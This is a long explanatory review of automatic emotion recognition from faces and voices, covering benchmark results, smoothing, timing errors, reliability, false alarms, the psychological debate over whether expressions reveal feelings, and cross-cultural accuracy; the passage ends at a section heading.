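Ratings of valence and arousal can also lag behind the recording. People often give them by moving a slider or joystick while it plays, and they commonly take a few seconds to notice a change and react. Unless researchers shift the ratings back to correct for this delay, the first seconds of an outburst are labelled "calm". A system trained on those ratings learns to respond late, and a system that responds promptly scores lower when tested against them.

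Finally, most speech collections have one label for each clip. To build training data, Wang and colleagues had to assume that a clip labelled "angry" was angry throughout. This assumption can be badly wrong. *Finding Emotions Where They Belong* (Mohamed, Hansen and Tan, 2026) examines two standard collections, IEMOCAP and MELD, and reports many clips with more than one speaker, overlapping talk, background laughter or no speech. MELD comes from the sitcom *Friends*, so a clip labelled "sad" may include a studio audience laughing.

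### Faces, frame by frame

Researchers usually test frame-level systems on Aff-Wild2, a large collection of videos filmed in uncontrolled conditions. The yearly Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW) competition is based on this collection. In the competition's expression task, a system must assign every frame to one of eight classes: neutral, Ekman's six emotions and "other".

Savchenko and Tsypliakova (2026), in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition*, describe an entry to the tenth edition. A network that had already learned expressions from AffectNet photographs converts each face into numbers, and a small classifier trained on Aff-Wild2 turns the numbers into probabilities for the eight classes. The classifier also corrects for how rarely some emotions occur. A separate classifier does the same for the sound. These are their results on the validation videos:

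| System | Smoothed over time | Frames labelled correctly | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | No | 42.2% | 0.32 |
| Voice only | Yes | 51.7% | 0.39 |
| Face only | No | 51.6% | 0.41 |
| Face only | Yes | 55.4% | 0.45 |
| Face and voice, with a confidence rule | Yes | 58.0% | 0.47 |

The confidence rule in the last row uses the original photograph-trained network's answer when that network's confidence is very high, and the new classifiers' answer otherwise. The best macro-F1 in the comparison, 0.56, comes from another team's entry to an earlier edition, which combined faces and sound in a more complex model. The comparison lists no accuracy for that entry, so 58% may not be the highest accuracy anyone has reached.

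The validation set's 280,532 labelled frames come from only 70 videos and, at 30 frames a second, last about 2.6 hours. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the result depends on a few dozen people and settings. Savchenko and Tsypliakova also chose their correction for rare emotions by maximising the F1 score on validation data. If that data came from the same 70 videos, as seems likely, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

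The other team, Ryumina and colleagues, saw its scores fall on new videos. They worked on the competition's valence and arousal task, which covers about 3 million frames from 584 people. Their best system combines the face, the voice and the output of a vision-language model that processes posture, gestures and surroundings. Its CCC, averaged over valence and arousal, fell from 0.66 on the development videos to 0.62 on the test videos. The face model alone fell further, from 0.62 to 0.54. The voice model alone reached only 0.40 on the development videos.

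These scores also depend on how carefully the researchers prepared the data. When a video showed several people and the software switched between them, the researchers removed the wrong faces by hand. When the software found no face in a frame, they reused the information from the nearest frame that had one. Live products can reuse information from earlier frames, but they have nobody to remove the wrong faces.

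### What smoothing repairs

Developers know that frame-level output fluctuates. Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Prompting*, built a chatbot that uses FaceReader to monitor the user's face and adds the detected emotion to the user's typed text. They describe raw output, even from professional software, as "inherently noisy and temporally unstable", and list head movement, jitter in the face tracking and brief facial movements among the causes.

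The standard way to limit the influence of one odd frame is a sliding window. For each frame, Savchenko and Tsypliakova average each emotion's probability over a fixed number of frames before and after it, and choose the emotion with the highest average. Stacchio and colleagues use a simpler version that records the strongest emotion once a second and takes a majority vote over three seconds.

Smoothing makes a system slower to respond. A window centred on the current frame includes later frames, so a live system with a three-second window has to run 1.5 seconds behind. Using only past frames avoids that wait, but the delay is similar because a new expression doesn't change the label until it fills about half the window. In both cases, expressions shorter than about 1.5 seconds will usually be missing from the output, including a quick wince or flash of annoyance that the product's user may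 have wanted to find.

Stacchio and colleagues chose a three-second window because earlier work on valence and arousal recommends one to three seconds. They also noticed that people mostly kept a neutral face while reading and typing, and that the informative expressions appeared around the time they finished a message. A much longer window would mix those expressions with many neutral ones.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much smoothing should help. As an illustration, suppose that a person stays content for a full minute, and that a system labels each second correctly 60% of the time. Suppose also that its errors are independent from one second to the next and spread evenly over seven other labels. Two successive labels match if both are right or if both are wrong in the same way:

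P(match) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 7 × (0.4 / 7)² ≈ 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38

The output therefore changes from one second to the next about 62% of the time, or roughly 36 times in the minute, although the person's emotion never changes. This would look terrible on a screen but would be easy to fix. Taking a vote over three seconds would give the right label about 73% of the time, and over nine seconds about 97%, with ties broken at random.

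Real systems improve much less. Smoothing raised the accuracy of the face model above from 51.6% to 55.4%. If its errors had been independent from frame to frame, a vote over three frames (a tenth of a second) would have raised accuracy to about 63%, and a vote over one second would have removed nearly every error. So most errors must last for many frames. The likely causes are things that change slowly or not at all, such as side lighting, glasses, or a resting face that the software classifies as sad. Some apparent errors may also come from long stretches where the annotators' labels are debatable.

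Persistent errors make the output look more reliable than it is. A system that labels someone's concentrating face "angry" for ten minutes produces a steady line, without the flicker that could warn a user that the labels may be wrong.

Smoothing improved the voice model more, by almost ten points, which suggests that more of its errors were short-lived. That would fit the finding that short windows of speech give unstable measurements. Smoothing also raised the CCC of Savchenko and Tsypliakova's face model from 0.47 to 0.51 for valence and from 0.54 to 0.62 for arousal.

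### Which emotion appears when in speech

Wang and colleagues named the equivalent task for speech "speech emotion diarization", after speaker diarization, which works out who speaks when. Their measure, the emotion diarization error rate (EDER), adds up four kinds of wrong time and divides by the length of the recording:

EDER = (false alarm + missed emotion + confusion + overlap) / duration

A false alarm is neutral time that the system labels as emotional, and missed emotion is emotional time that it labels as neutral. Confusion is time that it gives to the wrong emotion, and overlap is time when it reports an extra emotion alongside the correct one. Suppose someone speaks calmly for four seconds and then angrily for six. If the system reports anger from the 5-second mark to the 9-second mark and sadness for the last second, it misses one second of anger and confuses another. Two of the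 ten seconds are wrong, so its EDER is 20%.

To test systems this way, they released the Zaion Emotion Dataset (ZED), named after the French company where two of them worked. It contains 180 clips from YouTube videos such as comedy shows, victim interviews and sports commentary. Each clip has one stretch of happiness, sadness or anger, which may fill the clip or have neutral speech before or after it. Five annotators marked where the emotion began and ended, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 when their markings were compared in slices of a hundredth of a second. But the team kept only clips that fitted one of these simple patterns, and the clips total 17 minutes.

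The best of three models, based on WavLM, had an EDER of 30.2%. Wang and colleagues also checked whether it found the right sequence of emotions in each clip, ignoring the exact timing. It did so in 42% of clips, but the average hides a steep decline as the pattern gets more complicated:

| Pattern in the clip | Clips | Sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion throughout | 30 | 83% |
| Emotion at the start or the end | 129 | 37% |
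| Emotion in the middle | 21 | 14% |

The model worked well only when the emotion never changed, and then a single label for the whole clip would have been enough. The training data may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues created the data by joining clips with different labels, mostly recordings of actors, so the model learned abrupt switches from neutral speech to full emotion.

Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, compared a model with people on this task. The model's EDER was 38.2%, against 32.1% for six Chinese listeners and 28.2% for six German listeners. This is weak evidence about how far machines trail people. The model appears to be the one that Wang and colleagues released in 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how newer systems would do. It was tested on only 24 English clips from ZED, while the listeners had 72 clips in Chinese,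 German and English, which included their own languages. The listeners also had to cut out the part of each clip that expressed the emotion most clearly, whereas the model labelled every slice.

Even listeners who could replay a clip disagreed with the reference for about 30% of its duration. The model did slightly better than both groups of listeners on happiness, with an error rate (EDER) of 27.5%, and much worse on sadness, at 50.3%.

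Mohamed and colleagues tested newer models that take in sound and reply in text. They joined two to four clips from IEMOCAP or MELD into one recording, usually with a pause between them and sometimes with the speakers overlapping. The model had to label the start, end and emotion of each stretch of speech, choosing from eight emotions. The researchers divided each recording into slices of 0.25 seconds and calculated an F1 score, counting a slice as correct only if the model had given it the right emotion. If a speaker is angry from second 2 to second 4 and the model labels only seconds 2.5 to 3.5 as anger, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 67%.

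The researchers' own model, trained for this task, had F1 scores of 54.6% on the MELD recordings and 63.7% on the IEMOCAP ones. The best existing model, Audio-Reasoner, scored 31.4% and 28.6%. It named the right emotion for 46% of the stretches in MELD, so it often recognised an emotion but got its timing wrong. The researchers' model named 57% of the MELD emotions correctly, only slightly more than its F1 score, so most of its remaining mistakes were probably wrong emotions, not wrong times.

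These times are fairly easy to find, because most of the boundaries fall at pauses between separate clips. Mohamed and colleagues state that their boundaries mark where speech starts and stops, not where an emotion does. A model could do very well on this test and still miss the moment a speaker loses patience halfway through a sentence, the kind of change ZED tries to measure.

### Short answers on the telephone

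Real conversations contain many utterances of a second or less. In more than 2,000 of the calls that Michael and colleagues studied, about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP. Three people labelled 150 turns from six calls, 75 as frustrated and 75 as not frustrated. The researchers then gave each turn to several general models, either as sound or as a transcript. The table shows the balanced accuracy, another name for UAR, of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing would score 50%.

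| Length of the turn | Turns | From the sound | From the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 47 | 60% | 55% |
| 2–3 words | 24 | 72% | 56% |
| 4–5 words | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 6–10 words | 34 | 74% | 65% |
| 11–20 words | 22 | 66% | 71% |
| 21 words or more | 13 | 80% | 64% |
| All | 150 | 71% | 67% |

The groups are small, and the 90% for transcripts is based on ten turns. Still, the model did little better than chance on single words, even when it had the audio. It sometimes got the word itself wrong. When one patient said "No", the model gave a long explanation of why the tone of the word "Yeah" was calm.

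All three human annotators agreed almost as often on one-word turns (75%) as on turns of eleven words or more (79%). They could listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models received only the turn itself. Context matters for an answer like "No". One patient said it twice, eighteen turns apart, and the annotators heard it as calm the first time and frustrated the second. But when the researchers also gave the models up to six of the patient's earlier turns, their accuracy at judging short turns from sound fell by about 15 points. The models seem to have been unable to use the context that presumably helped the annotators.

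Ufonia was testing its own market, so it has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't check the labels because the company can't share the recordings. But the findings are unflattering to Ufonia, whose voice agent works from transcripts. The researchers picked the calls partly for low satisfaction ratings, so frustration is more common in them than in ordinary calls.

### Does the same expression get the same label twice?

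Psychologists say a measuring instrument has test-retest reliability if it gives about the same result when nothing has changed. Amano (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, tested this for a commercial face-analysis product used in Japan. Forty healthy Japanese adults aged 18 to 30 held a positive, a neutral and a negative expression for 30 seconds each in front of a webcam, then repeated all three half an hour later. The software classified every frame as positive, neutral or negative, and the most common classification became the label for the whole 30 seconds.

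The labels from the two sessions agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.66, where confusing positive with negative counts as a worse error than confusing either with neutral. The distinction between positive and neutral was very repeatable (kappa 0.85), but the distinction between negative and neutral was much less so (kappa 0.36, confidence interval 0.16 to 0.57). Each label already summarised 30 seconds of video, which is far more smoothing than a live display could use.

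Some of the inconsistency must come from the participants, because people don't make a sad face the same way every time. The experiment can't separate this from inconsistency in the software. The conditions were otherwise easy, with a quiet laboratory, a well-placed camera and deliberate expressions.

The study also measured how steady the software was within each pose. In 13.3% of the 30-second recordings (16 of 120), no category covered as much as 75% of the frames. In 82% of the recordings, one category covered at least 90%. Some of the instability may again come from the people being recorded, since a face tires and relaxes when someone holds an expression for half a minute. The figures also don't measure how often the label changed. A recording that is 75% negative and 25% neutral could contain one switch or two hundred, and the difference would matter a great deal to a user watching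 a live display.

The software's output was usually steady, but on negative expressions it often stayed wrong. For negative versus neutral expressions, agreement between its labels and the expressions participants were trying to hold had a kappa of 0.15, which was not reliably better than chance. Errors in the Aff-Wild2 results also lasted too long for smoothing to remove them.

Unlike older classifiers, general models can give different answers to the same recording. Michael and colleagues ran each model three times on every turn, with a setting that allows some randomness, and balanced accuracy differed by up to 8.7 points between runs. Individual labels could vary more than that, since two runs with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

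A trained classifier gives the same answer to the same recording every time, but retraining it can change the answer. The same team trained small classifiers on WavLM features from 30 calls three times, changing only which calls they used for training and which for testing. Although there were only two possible labels, the three versions of one type of classifier disagreed on 29% of the 714 turns, and the three versions of another type disagreed on 13%. A product that updates its model every few months may therefore report a change in a person's mood when only the model has changed.

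### Rare emotions and false alarms

Many proposed uses involve watching for something uncommon, such as distress. Suppose, as an illustration, that a person is distressed for 1% of an hour, which is 36 seconds. A system detects 60% of those seconds and raises a false alarm in 5% of all the others:

- Real alarms: 0.60 × 36 ≈ 22 seconds
- False alarms: 0.05 × 3,564 ≈ 178 seconds

The alarm is on for about 200 seconds, and only about 11% of that time is real distress. To raise that share to half, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6% without missing any more distress.

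If the errors were independent from one second to the next, the developers could remove nearly all the false alarm seconds by requiring several in a row. If the errors persist, the 178 false seconds would come in a few long spells, perhaps whenever the person frowns at a difficult page. They would also be spread unevenly across people, with some setting off the alarm constantly and others never.

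A low EDER would not reveal any of this, because a system can score well on EDER by always answering "neutral", just as it can on plain accuracy. The system in the example would get about 5% of the hour wrong, far better than any EDER above, but a system that never reported distress would get only 1% wrong.

The clinical calls show that the illustration is realistic. One annotator labelled every turn in 24 of them, and the researchers kept every turn with a clear label instead of balancing frustrated and calm ones. Frustration may still be more common in these calls than in ordinary ones, because the researchers screened calls for signs of dissatisfaction. Of the 270 one-word answers, 18 were frustrated. When prompted to attend to the tone of voice, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 77 answers as frustrated. Going by the published counts, only ten of those (13%) were correct, and the model missed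 the other eight frustrated answers.

Without that instruction, the same model flagged very few one-word answers as frustrated, and across all 30 calls it caught only 4 of the 39 that were. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, also caught only 4, even with the instruction. Given just the transcript, no model caught more than 4, and most raised almost no false alarms on these answers. A clinic using one of these set-ups would either miss nearly every frustrated "no" or have to check several false alarms for each one it caught.

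## Does a face or a voice show what a person feels?

Faces and voices are only loosely linked to what a person feels. People who feel angry, happy or disgusted make the textbook face for that emotion more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't make it. The scores in the sections above compare software with what observers perceived or what actors intended to express, so a system could match both perfectly and still be wrong about the feeling. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) points out that the developers of several face-reading tools took the link between feeling and expression for granted, although psychologists still dispute it.

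### Two accounts of why faces move

The basic emotion view comes from Paul Ekman, and before him from Charles Darwin. Most of the software uses Ekman's six categories. The view holds that a few emotions are inherited responses to recurring problems, such as a predator or rotten food, and that each has its own bodily changes and typical expression. According to van Heijst and colleagues (2023), theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Basic emotion researchers treat the scowl as a prototype that not every angry person shows. They explain departures from it mainly by display rules, the social conventions about which feelings a person may show. For example, a shop assistant who is furious with a customer may smile because the job requires it.

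The best argument for this view is that it explains why particular movements go with particular emotions. Widening the eyes in fear may enlarge the field of vision, and wrinkling the nose in disgust may reduce how much contaminated air a person breathes in. These matches between movement and function would be a coincidence if expressions were arbitrary conventions. The view also predicts that people everywhere will recognise the same expressions, which the next section examines.

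The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known constructionist, argues that the brain assembles each episode of emotion from bodily sensations, memories and the situation, using emotion concepts that the person has learned. On this view, "anger" names a varied group of episodes with no standard facial expression. The best argument for this is that different facial movements are useful in different circumstances. A scowl may help an angry driver in an argument over a parking space but ruin an angry employee's request for a pay rise.

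Measurements of the body also support the constructionists. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) cites statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments, which found no pattern of heart rate, breathing or sweating that reliably marks any one emotion. People may sweat more, less or the same amount when they are angry. This counts against theories in which anger has its own bodily programme, though current instruments may be too crude to detect one.

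Both views are hard to refute because display rules or "context" can explain away nearly any mismatch between feeling and face. Barrett and colleagues admit that experiments almost always test the idea of standard expressions against chance and rarely against a specific rival prediction.

The two camps are closer than their arguments suggest on a point that matters to software buyers, since neither claims that a camera can simply tell what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues quote two prominent basic emotion researchers, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. In a published *Debate* with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro also accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they look for signals in voice, gaze, posture and touch as well. *Lisa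 Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a book review on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they disagree much less than they think.

### When can someone infer a feeling from a face?

The 2019 review had five authors, including a computer-vision researcher and a specialist in child development. Some had earlier published experiments that used the posed faces they now criticised. They asked whether the evidence was good enough for those relying on it, such as technology companies and courts, and didn't try to settle the theoretical dispute.

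Inferring anger from a scowl requires the probability that someone is angry given that they are scowling. Most studies measure something else, the probability that someone scowls given that they are angry. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for getting from one to the other:

- Reliability: people usually make the expression when they feel the emotion.
- Specificity: they rarely make it otherwise.
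- Generalizability: both of these hold across studies, situations and populations.
- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person really is in that emotional state.

They called rates of 70% to 90% strong evidence, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak, using thresholds from earlier work. They assessed only the first three conditions because hardly any studies test validity.

An invented example shows why reliability isn't enough. Suppose a person is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those. In the other 1,900 moments the person scowls 5% of the time, perhaps from concentration or bright sun, which adds 95 scowls. Software that detected every scowl and reported each one as anger would be right 25 times out of 120, or 21%, and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. A scowl raises the chance of anger from 5% to 21%, but the report "angry" would still usually be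 false. A better camera or neural network wouldn't help, because the software already detects every scowl.

### How often people make the expected face

For spontaneous expressions, Barrett and colleagues relied mainly on a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion, so no emotion rated above "weak". In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement of the review (2019), Barrett said people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay that Pocket republished, gives about 35%, but that includes partial scowls.

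The evidence on specificity is worse, because most studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion. The 5% in the example above is invented because no good measurement exists. This seems the most important gap in the literature for anyone who wants to build a product on it.

The Duchenne smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. People can produce it on purpose when they aren't happy, despite its reputation as the sign of genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 made one. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' self-reported happiness did. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined the studies that other psychologists had cited as evidence that the smile signals happiness, and found that no single study supported treating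 it solely as a sign of positive feeling.

People make the expected faces much more consistently when they pose. If a researcher reads out "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it" and asks for the matching face, people tend to produce a near-textbook scowl. Such poses show what people believe anger looks like. This helps explain why software scores so well on standardised pictures, since the people posing and the people labelling the pictures share the same stereotype.

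Even posed expressions vary more when the instructions are more detailed. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Raters judged which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

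### One correlation, two readings

Two of the researchers behind the pooled analysis then published a fuller version. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three meta-analyses:

| What they pooled | Average result |
|---|---|
| How often the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion | 0.13 |
| The same, also counting partial expressions | 0.23 |
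| Correlation between the intensity of the reported feeling and of the expression | 0.30 |

The complete expression appeared roughly one time in eight. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied a lot between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

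Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. By their calculation, the link between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than just over three-quarters of the pooled results from earlier reviews of research on personality and social behaviour. They also objected that the original main analyses left out studies that followed the same person through several feelings, and that the analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. Including these studies, they argued, would make the link stronger still.

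Witkower and colleagues have a fair point that a correlation of 0.30 is respectable in psychology, and it is good evidence against the idea that faces and feelings are unrelated. But an association can support a theory and still be too weak for a product that judges individuals. If feeling and expression both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.30, then for two people picked at random, the one with the stronger expression will also have the stronger feeling about 60% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.60), compared with 50% by chance.

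Some of the weakness in the correlation must come from imperfect measurement. People can misreport their feelings, some have trouble putting them into words, and there is no objective test of emotion to use instead. Suppose self-reports had a reliability of 0.7 and the coding of faces 0.8, which are guesses that allow for a lot of error. A measured correlation of 0.30 would then mean a true one of about 0.40 (0.30 / √(0.7 × 0.8)), and the chance that the more expressive of two random people also feels the emotion more strongly would rise to 63%.

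The objection about studies that follow one person seems more promising. Some people have lively faces and others hardly move theirs, so comparing different people could hide a link within each person. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis matches* (2024) found much higher correlations within players. The correlation was 0.58 between positive feelings and positive expressions after won points, and 0.64 between negative feelings and negative expressions after lost points. By the same calculation as before, the stronger of two expressions from one player would go with the stronger feeling about 70% of the time.

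Some of the expression ratings came from the players themselves, who may have made their ratings of expression and feeling match. But two outside coders found something similar. After won points, each one-step rise in a player's reported feeling roughly doubled the odds that both coders saw an expression. The study used human judgement, not software, and competitive tennis provokes stronger and more open reactions than an office does. Still, it suggests that a system that learned one person's habits could do better than the meta-analyses imply.

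Newer work hasn't changed the overall estimate much. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), a review that calls for more research on spontaneous expressions, cites both sides of the 2021 dispute and describes the relationship between expression and feeling as above chance but "weak and variable". Nikolic and colleagues (2026), introducing a journal issue on how emotional expressions arise, describe them as the product of several processes that affect one another, including a person's appraisal of the situation, brain circuits for emotion and signals from the body. They also describe expressions as serving a function for the person making them, beyond communicating with others. If expressions do arise from several interacting processes, inferring the cause of a movement will be difficult whichever theory of emotion is correct.

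### Comparing software with what people report

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) provides the most encouraging evidence for face software. In this experiment, researchers applied neural networks to 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the experiences people reported. They then used another network to measure 36 movements, mostly action units, once a second, to find which movements made up each dimension.

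So software can find patterns in faces that go with reported feelings, and more of them than the traditional six. But with 45,231 videos, even a weak link will show up if it is consistent. A buyer can't tell from the 12 dimensions how often a system would be right about one person in one clip. The network's 36 measurements were also averages over each whole video, not second-by-second labels.

Smaller studies have found less of a link between face and feeling. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (2017), 29 people watched films chosen to surprise, amuse, disgust or sadden them. The viewers' reported feelings significantly predicted only three of the 20 action units analysed: raising the inner brows, tightening the eyelids and raising the upper lip. Pulling up the lip corners, the main movement in a smile, wasn't among them, although some of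 the films were comic. A study this small can detect only strong links, so it may have missed weaker ones.

Often the face does nothing that software can measure. Franěk and Petružálek (2021), in *Viewing Natural vs. Urban Images and Emotional Facial Expressions*, showed 66 Czech students photographs of forests and city streets for 15 seconds each while AFFDEX, a widely used commercial program, scored their faces for seven emotions from 0 to 100. The average scores were below 1 and did not differ significantly between forests and streets, although many earlier studies had found that people report better moods after looking at nature. Franěk and Petružálek suggest that the scenes may have been too ordinary or the viewing time too short. They did not ask the students how they felt, so the study can't show whether the students felt very little or felt something mild that didn't show on their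 faces, and AFFDEX would give the same score in both cases.

Validation studies of commercial products often don't test whether the product detects what people feel. In the Kokoro Sensor test described earlier, the volunteers posed their expressions, and Amano had screened them with a mood questionnaire to exclude anyone in a markedly bad mood. The correct label for a cheerful student posing a sad face was therefore "negative".

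The volunteers in that study also rated how well the software's output matched the emotion they had meant to show. For negative faces, 85% agreed that it matched, although the software had not done reliably better than chance at telling those faces from neutral ones. The two results measure somewhat different things, but a likely explanation for the gap is that people accept a plausible label when a computer offers one. If so, asking users whether an emotion app "gets them right" is a poor way to test it.

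There is much less evidence for voices, because few datasets include speakers' ratings of their own emotions. In the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues studied, observers' ratings of arousal barely agreed with the speakers' own. A speech system that copied those observers perfectly would have been just as poor at tracking how activated the speakers felt. This is striking because speech systems score best on arousal. But the result comes from one collection of monologues, and it shouldn't carry too much weight until someone repeats it on conversations.

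### Is it enough to match observers?

Developers can reply that their software is meant to label a face or voice as an ordinary observer would, not to detect what the person actually feels. They can argue that this is useful because people also judge each other's feelings by what they see and hear.

For some purposes, it is enough to know how a person comes across. A film archive that wants viewers to be able to search for tense scenes does not need to know what the actors felt. The same is true of testing whether an animated character looks friendly, coaching someone whose presentations sound bored, or finding calls in which customers sounded angry so that a manager can review them. In all these cases a panel of viewers or listeners could settle whether a label was right, so the accuracy scores in the earlier sections measure the relevant thing.

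Software that predicts only what observers perceive is inadequate when someone will act on the feeling itself. A clinic looking for distress between appointments needs to know how a patient feels, even if the patient hides it well. A company testing an advert needs to know whether it moved people. If the software learns only from observers' judgements, its errors add to theirs. For example, if its output correlates at 0.7 with those judgements, and the judgements correlate at 0.3 with what people feel, its output would correlate with the feeling at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, assuming it has no other source of information about the feeling. Perfect agreement with observers would raise this only to 0.3.

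Comparing the software with human observers also makes it look better than it is, because the observers who label its training data know less than people do in ordinary life. They usually judge an isolated clip or photograph without knowing what happened before it. In the study of professional actors, people's ratings of a face changed when they also read the scenario the actor was portraying. A colleague in the room already knows the situation and can ask how the person feels.

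The answers that raters can choose from also affect which emotion they report. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 87 experiments, nearly all of which used posed faces and a short list of emotion words. People looking at faces from their own culture chose the expected word 72% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the emotion. Agreement fell when researchers let people use their own words, and when they offered other options, people described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". So a dataset that limits raters to eight emotion words can label a face as angry when the same raters, using their own words, would have said the person was thinking hard.

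Some vendors have claimed to do more than match observers' judgments. Barrett and colleagues report that in 2018 Microsoft was offering a service that promised to detect what a person was feeling from video of their face. A product that only matches observers should word its output as something like "most people would say this person looks angry". Barrett and colleagues would go further and have the software report only the scowl.

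They suggest that a system might in principle infer feelings by combining many weak clues, such as facial movements, posture, tone of voice, heart activity and who else is present, and by learning one person's patterns at a time. The higher correlations within tennis players fit this idea. Building such a system would mean recording each user closely across many situations and repeatedly asking how they felt, which is far more intrusive than pointing a webcam at them.

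## Do the systems work across languages and cultures?

Emotion recognition systems usually work less well outside the places their training data came from. In a 2026 experiment, a model trained on German speech identified the emotion in 99% of German clips but only 52% of Chinese ones. Training on recordings in the new language closes most of this gap. The evidence on how well systems read adults' faces across cultures is less direct.

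Emotion recognition software can fail in a new country for two reasons. People there may express and judge emotions differently, so the same expression may need a different label. Or they may express emotions in much the same way, but the model makes mistakes on their voices and faces because it was trained on only a few populations. Training on more varied recordings can fix the second problem. The first also requires raters who know the local conventions.

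Testing foreign listeners on the same recordings helps to explain why the software fails. If they also struggle, the speakers probably express emotion differently from the listeners, but if they do well, the software's training data is the more likely cause.

### How well people judge other cultures

*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) pooled research from the previous decades and found that people everywhere recognised emotions better than chance, but did better with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. Psychologists call this the in-group advantage. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a note on the website of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that across 87 articles and more than 22,000 people, average agreement on posed photographs was just under 80% for faces from the viewer's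 own culture and 68% for faces from other cultures.

The advantage shrank when groups had more contact, for example by living in the same nation. Members of a majority were also worse at judging a minority than the minority was at judging them. So if most of a dataset's raters belong to a country's majority, their labels for minority faces are likely to be less accurate.

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020) pooled 37 studies of how well people recognise emotions in voices, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised many emotions in speakers from other cultures more often than chance would predict, but were more accurate with speakers from their own. Accuracy fell as the cultural distance between speaker and listener grew.

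Researchers disagree about why outsiders do worse. The note on Barrett's website attributes it to experience, since people know the facial structure of their own culture better. Another explanation is that expressions have something like accents that vary by culture. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, tested this with composite faces made from only the left or only the right half of a face. Participants from the United States, India and Japan judged faces from all three countries. The in-group advantage was larger for the left-half composites. Both kinds of composite show the same person, so familiarity with facial structure can't easily explain the difference, and something in the expression must contribute.

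Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of how people produce facial expressions in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. They concluded that expressions are largely universal, with cultural differences that depend on whether people pose them or make them spontaneously. In one study, athletes from many countries reacted to winning and losing at the 2004 Olympics with similar expressions. In another, students from Quebec and Gabon used different facial muscles when posing some emotions.

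In an older experiment described in the review, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students smiled to hide their reactions, while the Americans' expressions did not change. Software trained on more Japanese faces would still wrongly report happiness here if raters had labelled such smiles "happy".

### People with little exposure to Western faces

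Most of the studies in the 2002 analysis compared groups who could have learned each other's expressions from films or travel. Small-scale societies offer a stricter test of whether expressions are universal. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults from northern Tanzania and 45 American adults, and asked them to describe each face in their own words. The Americans gave the expected emotion word 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%.

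About two-thirds of the Hadza participants called the scowling face angry, but some also used that word for the wrinkled nose, the gasp and the pout. They often described actions instead of feelings, and many called the pouting face "crying". About half of their answers mentioned an action, compared with 6% of the Americans' answers.

Vocabulary may explain part of the gap. The researchers found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, whereas English has hundreds for emotion alone. In a second experiment, participants heard a short story about an emotional event and picked the matching face from two photographs, so they didn't have to find a word. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, 90% of the Hadza participants did better than chance. When the two faces were matched in pleasantness and arousal, such as a scowl and a fearful gasp, only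 58% did.

Barrett was one of the researchers, and the study supports her side of the dispute over basic emotions. But Gendron and colleagues also report evidence against that side. They count 11 experiments in small-scale societies since 2008, of which four support universal recognition of emotion and seven found substantial variation.

The Hadza could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones fairly well, so a face system that rates valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an expression is) may work better across cultures than one that chooses among "angry", "afraid" and "disgusted".

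### Six million videos

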